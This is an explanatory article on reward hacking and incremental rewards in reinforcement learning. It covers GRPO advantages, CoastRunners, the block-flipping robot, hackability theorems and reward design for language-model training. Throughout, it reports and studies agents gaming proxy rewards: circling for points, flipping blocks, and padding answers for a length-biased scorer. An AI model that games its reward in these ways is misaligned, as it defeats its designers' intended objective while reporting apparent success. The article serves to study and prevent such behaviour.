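# Reward hacking and incremental rewards: guiding a learning agent without giving it something to exploit

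## Why a reward must guide learning, and how guidance is exploited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right behaviour. Engineers have used it to train robots, programs that play Go and video games, and language models that solve mathematical problems. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. People have to decide what to reward.

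If a program is rewarded only for complete success, the reward may come so seldom that the program has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add incremental rewards for progress short of full success. But a program can sometimes collect these rewards without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Designers have to give enough guidance for learning to start while leaving as little as possible to exploit.

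### How a score changes behaviour

The learner is called the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines a state *s* as a complete description of the environment at one moment, though the agent often sees only part of it. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, written π, which in current systems is usually a neural network. Often the policy gives each possible action *a* in state *s* a probability π(*a*|*s*), and the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

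One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds only about 0.35. They discount partly because an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not be finite, and partly because a reward now intuitively seems worth more than the same reward later. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The designers' intentions affect this average only through the rewards they wrote down.

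Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the model, and an episode is one complete answer.

Policy-gradient methods, which OpenAI's *Part 3* introduces, train such a policy in a loop. The agent makes a number of attempts with its current policy, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a return. For each attempt, the method computes the direction in which to change the network's parameters θ to make that attempt's actions more probable. It multiplies this direction by the attempt's advantage *A*, which is how much better the attempt scored than a baseline, so the attempt contributes *A* · Σₜ ∇θ log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) to the update. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage further from zero has a larger effect. The agent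 then makes new attempts with the updated policy.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict returns, and for language models this second network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

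advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose the model gives eight answers, of which two are right and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes the whole text of a right answer more likely, including any bad steps.

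Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A rare success, if the model produces one, is therefore strongly reinforced. One right answer among sixteen has an advantage of +3.87, whereas each of eight right answers among sixteen has an advantage of +1.

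If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. Implementations add a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so every advantage comes out as 0. The same happens when all eight are right. In either case, the question contributes nothing to the update, however much computing the answers took.

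This wastes computation in large training runs. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance and at Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics with 16 answers per question. As training went on, more questions produced only right answers, so each batch held fewer questions the model could learn from. The researchers discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and sampled further questions until the batch was full. They added this change last, after several others, and it raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The discarded answers still take computing time to generate, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, but the model reached the same performance sooner with the filter than without it. The filter stops the training run from spending updates on problems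 the model never solves, but it cannot teach the model to solve them.

### A lock with ten digits

A lock whose code has ten digits, each 0 or 1, shows how much difference incremental reward can make. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. If only the full code earns a reward, an agent that guesses at random needs 1,024 tries on average, or about 512 if it never repeats a failed guess. A code with nine correct digits scores the same as a code with none, so a failed guess doesn't show the agent which digits to change. A group of 64 random guesses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, would contain no success about 94% of the time, and the GRPO update would then be zero.

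Suppose the lock instead gives one point for each correct digit as the agent enters it. The agent tries 0, and if no point comes, the digit must be 1, so a ten-digit code takes at most twenty tries. A twenty-digit code takes at most forty tries with these points and more than a million on average without them, because each extra digit adds at most two tries with the points but doubles the search without them. GRPO would benefit too. If each guess scored one point per correct digit, random ten-digit codes would score around five points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and almost every group would contain differences to learn from.

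The lock is an easy case, though, because each digit is right or wrong regardless of the others, and the agent can earn a digit's point only by getting it right. A small change to the rewards lets the agent exploit them. Suppose that the agent starts with all ten digits wrong and flips one digit per step. It gets a point whenever a digit changes from wrong to right and loses nothing when the digit changes back. Opening the lock earns ten more points and ends the episode. Without discounting, the direct route earns 20 points in ten steps. Flipping a single digit back and forth for a hundred steps earns 50 points without opening the lock. In an episode of a hundred steps, the highest-scoring plan is to keep flipping digits and open the lock on the last step, for 65 points. The reward for opening the lock was correct, but the points for individual digits gave the agent a reason to delay.

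### CoastRunners

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei from December 2016, described an agent trained to play it. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, which most people take to be the point of the game. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the route and did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

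The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps so that it came round just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players. According to OpenAI, the score was also higher than any the boat could have reached by completing the course in the normal way. Circling therefore earned more reward than racing, so the agent had not simply learned badly and got stuck. Further training would not have pushed it back towards the finish line.

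The GRPO formula came years after this boat example, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven finish the race and score 100 each, and one circles in the lagoon and scores 120. The mean is 102.5 and the standard deviation is about 6.6, so circling has an advantage of +2.65 and each finished race has one of −0.38. The update makes circling more likely and finishing less likely, so the next group will probably contain more circling. The agent needs to find the exploit by chance only once or twice before ordinary training makes it common.

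Finishing the race was the intended objective, which is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it. The game's score was a proxy reward, a measurable reward used in training in place of the intended objective. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective, and such behaviour is called an exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues later defined reward hacking formally, in terms of expected returns, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

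The term "reward hacking" entered AI safety six months before the boat example, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for not seeing any messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes to clean up. The paper also describes a real case from an older kind of optimisation that imitates evolution, in which a circuit that was supposed to keep time turned into a radio and picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

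"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law as one cause of reward hacking. The law comes from economics and says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may normally track how much cleaning it does, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The correlation holds only while nothing is optimising the measure. Something similar plausibly happened in CoastRunners. People trying to win the race hit targets as they get round the course, so the score looks like a fair summary of both. The agent wasn't trying to win the race, so it could hit targets without getting round the course.

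Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and can't be put down to careless designers. An agent often perceives only part of what the reward is meant to measure, and a more complicated system has more places for a loophole. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Their evidence in 2016 was thin, and much of it was hypothetical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as an everyday practical issue. One of its examples is a language model that writes long explanations because the model scoring them has learned to associate length with quality.

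*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the reward function itself gives high reward to unwanted behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. The boat gamed its reward without touching the code that counted the points, so making that code perfectly secure would not have helped.

### A misstated objective and misleading hints

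Rewards can fail in two ways that need different fixes. The final reward may misstate the objective, so that even an agent that maximises it does the wrong thing. Or the final reward may be correct, but the extra rewards added to speed up learning lead the agent away from maximising it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego-stacking task with a misstated objective. The designers wanted a robot to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which is difficult, the agent flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. The designers could also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out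 one such condition. With the objective misstated, hints of any kind would only have helped the agent reach the wrong result sooner.

In the lock that rewards every change of a digit from wrong to right, the intermediate rewards are misleading, but the ten points for opening it are fine. The designer can keep those ten points and change only the other rewards, for example by subtracting a point whenever a correct digit becomes wrong again.

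CoastRunners is harder to classify because its two best-known accounts differ. OpenAI presents it as a misspecified reward function. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of poorly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping adds incremental rewards to an existing reward to speed up learning. In their account, the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. They add that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning calculated from changes in a score for how promising each state is.

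One way to decide between the two readings is to remove the hints and see what reward is left. In the lock example, a correct reward for opening the lock remains. In CoastRunners, OpenAI says the agent earned its points from the targets and mentions no separate reward for finishing. OpenAI's reading, that the final reward misstated the objective, therefore better describes what the agent was trained on. Krakovna and colleagues are right about why such a reward looks sensible, since targets along a racecourse seem to be there to lead the player round it. A designer can therefore fail to notice that the hints have become the whole reward.

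A better learning algorithm fixes neither fault. Krakovna and colleagues argue that it can make matters worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted. A reward that worked with one agent may therefore fail with a stronger one.

One response is to give no hints at all, which is roughly what *DAPO* did. The paper notes that training against a reward model, a model that has learned to predict people's judgements, usually runs into reward hacking. Its own reward was based on the final answer, with +1 if it was right and −1 if not. This was still flawed because, by default, an answer that ran past the length limit was cut off and penalised, even if its reasoning was sound. When the researchers left the cut-off answers out of the update instead, the AIME score rose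 from 30 to 36.

Rewarding the right answer worked there because the model could already solve some of the problems some of the time. An agent facing the ten-digit lock, or a robot that has never stacked a block, may make thousands of attempts without succeeding, so the designer has to reward partial progress. This is difficult because the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of completing the task.

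## When a proxy reward can be trusted

Rewarding partial progress makes the training reward differ from the intended objective, but some differences are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. In CoastRunners, though, the points for targets let an agent score higher by circling than by racing. Skalse and colleagues developed a general test for telling safe differences from unsafe ones.

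The test compares the proxy with a true reward, meaning a reward that would express the intended objective completely if anyone could write it down. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one of these rewards, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

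J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return. The definition doesn't depend on the training method. Researchers can't reliably predict which policies a neural network will pass through during training, so Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold for any sequence of policies.

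### A robot with three rooms to clean

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, so the true return is the number of rooms cleaned. The robot can either clean or leave each room, so there are eight possible policies.

Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, it becomes unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen. The robot can then raise its proxy reward only by cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can give up in exchange is a clean kitchen, so the number of clean rooms can't fall.

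The exact values matter too. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room cleaned is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are then worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom gets a proxy reward of 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 3.

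All this assumes that the robot follows one of eight fixed plans. A proxy that is safe under that assumption can become hackable when the policy gives each action a probability. In the earlier example, each room is worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room with a probability of 0.5, its expected proxy return is 1.0 and its expected true return is 1.5. Raising the probability for the attic to 0.6 and cutting the one for the kitchen to 0.3 increases the proxy return to 1.1 but lowers the true return to 1.4. Fixed plans only allowed the robot to swap the whole kitchen for the whole attic, but now it can accept a large drop in the kitchen's probability for a small rise in the attic's.

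### Why almost any difference leaves a bad trade

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions, because of how returns add up. The expected return of a policy is

J(π) = Σ R(*s*,*a*) · F(*s*,*a*)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, R(*s*,*a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and F(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the policy is expected to do so, with later visits discounted. The reward works like a price list and the policy like a shopping basket. Since the prices don't depend on the basket, the return is linear in the visit counts.

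If a proxy and the true reward differ in the relative values they assign, some change in how often the agent takes each action in each state will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. The agent does more of what the proxy overvalues and less of what it undervalues. The environment limits which combinations of these visit counts are possible, but within those limits, small changes to a policy that gives every action some probability can move the counts in any direction, so a harmful change of this kind is always available.

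Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it. An agent can't learn anything from a trivial reward, so a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer can build a different-looking reward that meets this condition, for example through potential-based shaping, but can't simplify the ranking itself.

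The theorem still applies if we consider only competent policies, the ones a good learning algorithm would settle on. It covers any set of policies that includes a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely. One such set is the policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best possible, however narrow the margin. Another is the policies that choose one action almost every time, as long as a little randomness remains.

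A finite list of policies leaves no room for such small adjustments. Skalse and colleagues showed that any true reward then has a useful, unhackable proxy that drops some of its distinctions between policies. Their proof changes the true reward gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, so no comparison has been reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the theorem also requires that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on a single line. Along a line, any non-trivial reward rises in one direction and falls in the other, so two such rewards either agree on every comparison or disagree on every one.

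The finite result is of limited use to designers. It shows that some safe simplification exists, which doesn't help a designer who has chosen the attic-only proxy. Policy-gradient training also works by shifting action probabilities, so the theorem about stochastic policies describes it better.

### From a possible bad trade to an actual one

Unhackability is a very strict standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition of hackability counts any loss of true reward, however small. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change along the way. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments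 by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a weaker test. Under this test, a proxy is misspecified only if the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true return than the agent could have earned. The robot that earns 1 for every room, when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, has a hackable proxy. But if it has time for the whole house, the best policy under the proxy is to clean all three rooms, which is also what the owner wants. If it has time for only two rooms, it might skip the kitchen, since any two rooms earn the same proxy reward. Whether the proxy is good enough therefore depends on the robot's situation as well as on the rewards.

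A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example that applies to rewarding progress. An agent moves between a common state with reward 0, an intermediate goal with reward −1 per step, and a final goal with a large reward M. After each visit to the final goal, the agent spends a very long time back in the common state. The proxy adds a reward for being at the intermediate goal, which treats a useful state as if it were valuable in itself. An agent that stays there can average a proxy reward of M/20 per step. This is much less than M, but the agent receives it on every step, whereas it can receive M only rarely. The policy with the best average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate goal permanently, and its true reward averages −1 per step.

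### Correct rewards in a learned world model

The same problem can occur even when the reward is correct. Some agents train or plan inside a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the state that follows each action. If the simulation is slightly wrong, a policy may earn a high return in it and a low one in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to world models. It holds the reward fixed and compares two models of the environment, which are exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under one model and a lower return under the other. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because the return isn't linear in a model's predictions. Changing one predicted transition also changes how often the agent reaches every later state. The new proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect its return. If the direction of change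 that increases return differs between the two models at some policy, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. If the directions match at every policy, the models rank all policies alike. Over the set of all stochastic policies, every learned model is therefore exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same return. The theorem for rewards follows as a special case. The reassuring result for finite lists of policies has no counterpart for world models.

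This paper also does something about the complaint that the definition counts trivial losses. It calls two models ε-exploitable only if there is a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Such reversals are impossible as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

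H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, H is 11 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 steps, which is within the limit. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and the model would have to be about a hundred times more accurate (δ = 0.0001 gives a limit of 101), because small prediction errors have more steps in which to build up. The bound is exact, so beyond it some models with the same error do produce such a reversal.

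### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The hackability theorem applies very widely, but it doesn't predict where training will end up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and derives a definite prediction.

In this model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The designers can't list everything they care about, so the proxy includes only J of the L attributes. The agent keeps increasing the proxy as far as it can. Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy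 includes.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The numbers below show one path an agent could take from a starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

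| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy helps, because revenue and engagement are low and can be improved with little loss elsewhere. Past the midpoint, each further gain in them does more harm than good, but someone watching only the proxy would still see steady improvement.

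The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world to an extreme in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute by a given amount never fall close to zero.

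These assumptions don't fit every task. A robot that earns a reward for stacking blocks may have nothing of value to sacrifice. If the agent can hold the omitted attributes fixed, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do with a large and unknown list of attributes. They also show that people can keep gaining if they update the proxy often enough to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

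### When the objective itself is a poor training reward

The theory so far supports keeping the training reward as close to the intended objective as possible. But it compares policies by their returns, without accounting for whether the agent can find them. An agent with limited time, memory or foresight may do better by the designers' standards if it trains on a different reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a problem with a definite answer, known as the optimal reward problem. They separate the measure that judges the agent, *F*, from the reward that trains it, *r*. For a particular learning agent, the best training reward is

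*r*\* = argmax over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the whole history of the agent learning with reward *r* in an environment drawn from some range of environments. The designer tries out rewards, lets the agent learn with each, and keeps the one that leads to the highest average *F*. The training reward becomes one more setting to tune, like the size of the learning steps.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal scored a point for each step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it couldn't eat while thirsty, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst, and gave each animal a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the animal only for being fed, which is what the score measured, did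 very badly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and between 0.5 and 1 for being fed.

The small extra penalty for thirst is an incremental reward, since it pushes the animal towards water before it can eat. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included such a penalty. However, results peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell off quickly on either side. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the animals drank more and didn't eat enough, so an incremental reward of the wrong size produced something close to reward hacking.

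A later experiment shows more clearly how badly a correct reward can serve a limited agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had looked. The designers' objective was the number of worms eaten. For comparison, Sorg and colleagues tested a bird that moved at random and a much more capable one that kept track of where it had searched.

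| Bird | Worms eaten per million steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird, rewarded only for worms | about 9 |
| Bird moving at random | 6,000 |
| Limited bird, tuned reward | 74,500 |
| Bird that tracks where it has searched | 115,300 |

The limited bird that earned a reward only for worms did far worse than chance, eating fewer than two worms in an average run of 200,000 steps. This was probably because it kept returning to where it had found a worm, though no new worm could appear there until it had eaten one somewhere else. The tuned reward added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current position, weighted nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The designers didn't value variety itself, but rewarding it made up for the bird's missing memory.

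### As the learner improves

How much a tuned reward helps depends on the learner's limitations. In another version of the experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths, a tuned reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as at least two extra steps of planning. No bird there needed to look more than eight steps ahead, and once it could plan that far, no reward did better than rewarding it only for worms.

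Sorg and colleagues tuned a new reward for each planning depth, so their results show the benefit disappearing but not harm. Harm could occur if designers tuned a reward for a weak learner and kept it as the learner improved. A reward weighted mostly toward variety doesn't rank policies by worms eaten. By the hackability theorem, some change of policy will then raise that reward while reducing the number of worms eaten, and a stronger learner is more likely to find that change.

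*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a simple case in which the best reward changes at every stage. The learner starts by choosing at random among all its actions. At first, the most useful reward gives the worst action the lowest possible score and all the others the highest. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the designer recomputes the reward to penalise the second worst too, and so on. If the designer stopped after the first stage, the learner would have no reason to prefer the best action to the second worst.

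Finding the best reward also takes a lot of computing. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate, but *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that this isn't feasible for larger problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. With either method, the designers need a trustworthy measure of how well each agent did. Counting worms is easy, but if the measure is itself a proxy, the search will favour training rewards that lead agents to exploit it.

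## Checking whether a reward for success alone is enough

Designers who have a trustworthy measure of success can use it as the training reward, giving the agent 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Whether the agent can learn from this success-only reward depends mostly on how often it already succeeds. Designers can find that out before training by letting the agent attempt each task a few dozen times.

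### How often a group contains both success and failure

Under GRPO, a task's rewards affect the update only if its group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. Suppose that each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. They all succeed with probability *p*ᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

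If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts at a task is about 97% at *p* = 0.2 and 1.6% at *p* = 0.001. At the lower rate, 100 tasks take 1,600 attempts, and on average fewer than two of those tasks affect the model.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
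| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |

The formula predicts the same share of wasted groups for a task the agent completes 95% of the time as for one it completes 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compared the formula with a GRPO run on 6,000 simulated prompts, and the predicted share matched the measured share almost perfectly.

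Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, use the formula to choose the group size. They estimate *p* on the hardest tasks with a small pilot, decide what share τ of the groups should be mixed, and set

*G* ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 80% of groups to be mixed, this gives 32 attempts per task at *p* = 0.05, about 160 at *p* = 0.01 and about 1,600 at *p* = 0.001. Pu and colleagues treat the result as a rough minimum, since real attempts aren't fully independent and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of *p*. A hundred failures in a row don't prove that the success rate is zero, because an agent with a 3% success rate has about a one in twenty chance of failing that many times.

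An average over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts because it completes half the tasks 40% of the time and never completes the others. In groups of 16 attempts, nearly every group from the first half is mixed and none from the second half is. The share of mixed groups is therefore about 50%, not the 97% calculated from the average success rate. Any spread in difficulty lowers the share, so designers should calculate it separately for each task, or at least for each level of difficulty.

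A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail can still change the model slightly. Many versions of GRPO penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty still acts when every advantage is zero. But it only pulls the model back towards its starting point and can't teach it the task.

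A mixed group doesn't guarantee useful learning either. A model that guesses the answers to true-or-false questions has a success rate of 50%, and almost all its groups are mixed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the success rate *p* into the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning and the probability of getting it some other way. GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned answer, and that advantage is largest when right answers are rare. Designers should therefore read some of the successful attempts before trusting a promising success rate.

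### Why long tasks rarely succeed

Success becomes much rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each of fifty steps right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. About 8% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain both successes and failures. With a hundred such steps, the agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the model needed more than 12 million attempts for a single success.

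A small improvement in each step also greatly raises the success rate. If the agent gets each of the fifty steps right 95% of the time, it completes the task 7.7% of the time, fifteen times as often as at 90% per step. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. A modest amount of preparation can therefore make a success-only reward usable.

Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so they may succeed more often than calculated here. But *Tev* (2026), which builds practice environments for such agents, reports that untrained open models succeed on its long tasks about one time in ten or less.

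Long attempts also take a lot of computing time. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, reports that one batch of attempts needed hundreds of hours of sandbox time. It rewards the agent for each test passed, on the grounds that a pass-or-fail result gives only one bit of information per attempt. One bit is the maximum, reached when success and failure are equally likely. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a result gives about 0.01 bits on average, because failure is almost always predictable.

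### The case for rewarding only success

In *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), the standard textbook in the field, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program, for example, should earn its reward for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so lost the game. Sutton and Barto suggest building any knowledge of good play into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how promising each position is.

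The hackability theorem supports this advice, because a reward that includes points for captured pieces no longer ranks policies by how often they win.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, strengthened the case for the advice for language models. The company trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. A rule compared the final answer with the correct one, or a program ran the model's code against tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer, but the company did not score the reasoning itself. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

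DeepSeek had also tried a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer, and gave three reasons for abandoning it. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, DeepSeek wrote that the policy will learn to exploit a trained reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek avoided using trained models to score final answers in R1-Zero for similar reasons.

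This was one team's experience with mathematics and code, where a rule can check the answer. The starting model could also already solve some of the problems. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. The final R1 model needed more than rules. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on worked examples, and later used reward models for qualities that no rule could check, such as helpfulness.

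### What researchers found when they compared the two

According to the mixed-group calculation, success-only training should stall when success is very rare and work when it is fairly common. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports both outcomes for video-generating models trained with a success-only reward on several kinds of puzzle. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it started at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. If every FlowFree puzzle had the same 2.4% chance of being solved, about one in six groups of eight attempts would be mixed, so one might expect at least a little progress. Perhaps the successes came from a few easy puzzles and didn't help the model learn to solve the rest.

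When success is less rare, incremental rewards may speed up learning without improving the final result. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned faster with rewards for turning the right way, but an agent without them caught up by the end of training. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, also found that a dense reward sped up early progress but led to similar final performance as a success-only reward. The dense reward came from a large vision-language model that made each round of attempts about three times slower, so the researchers used the success-only reward for their main experiments.

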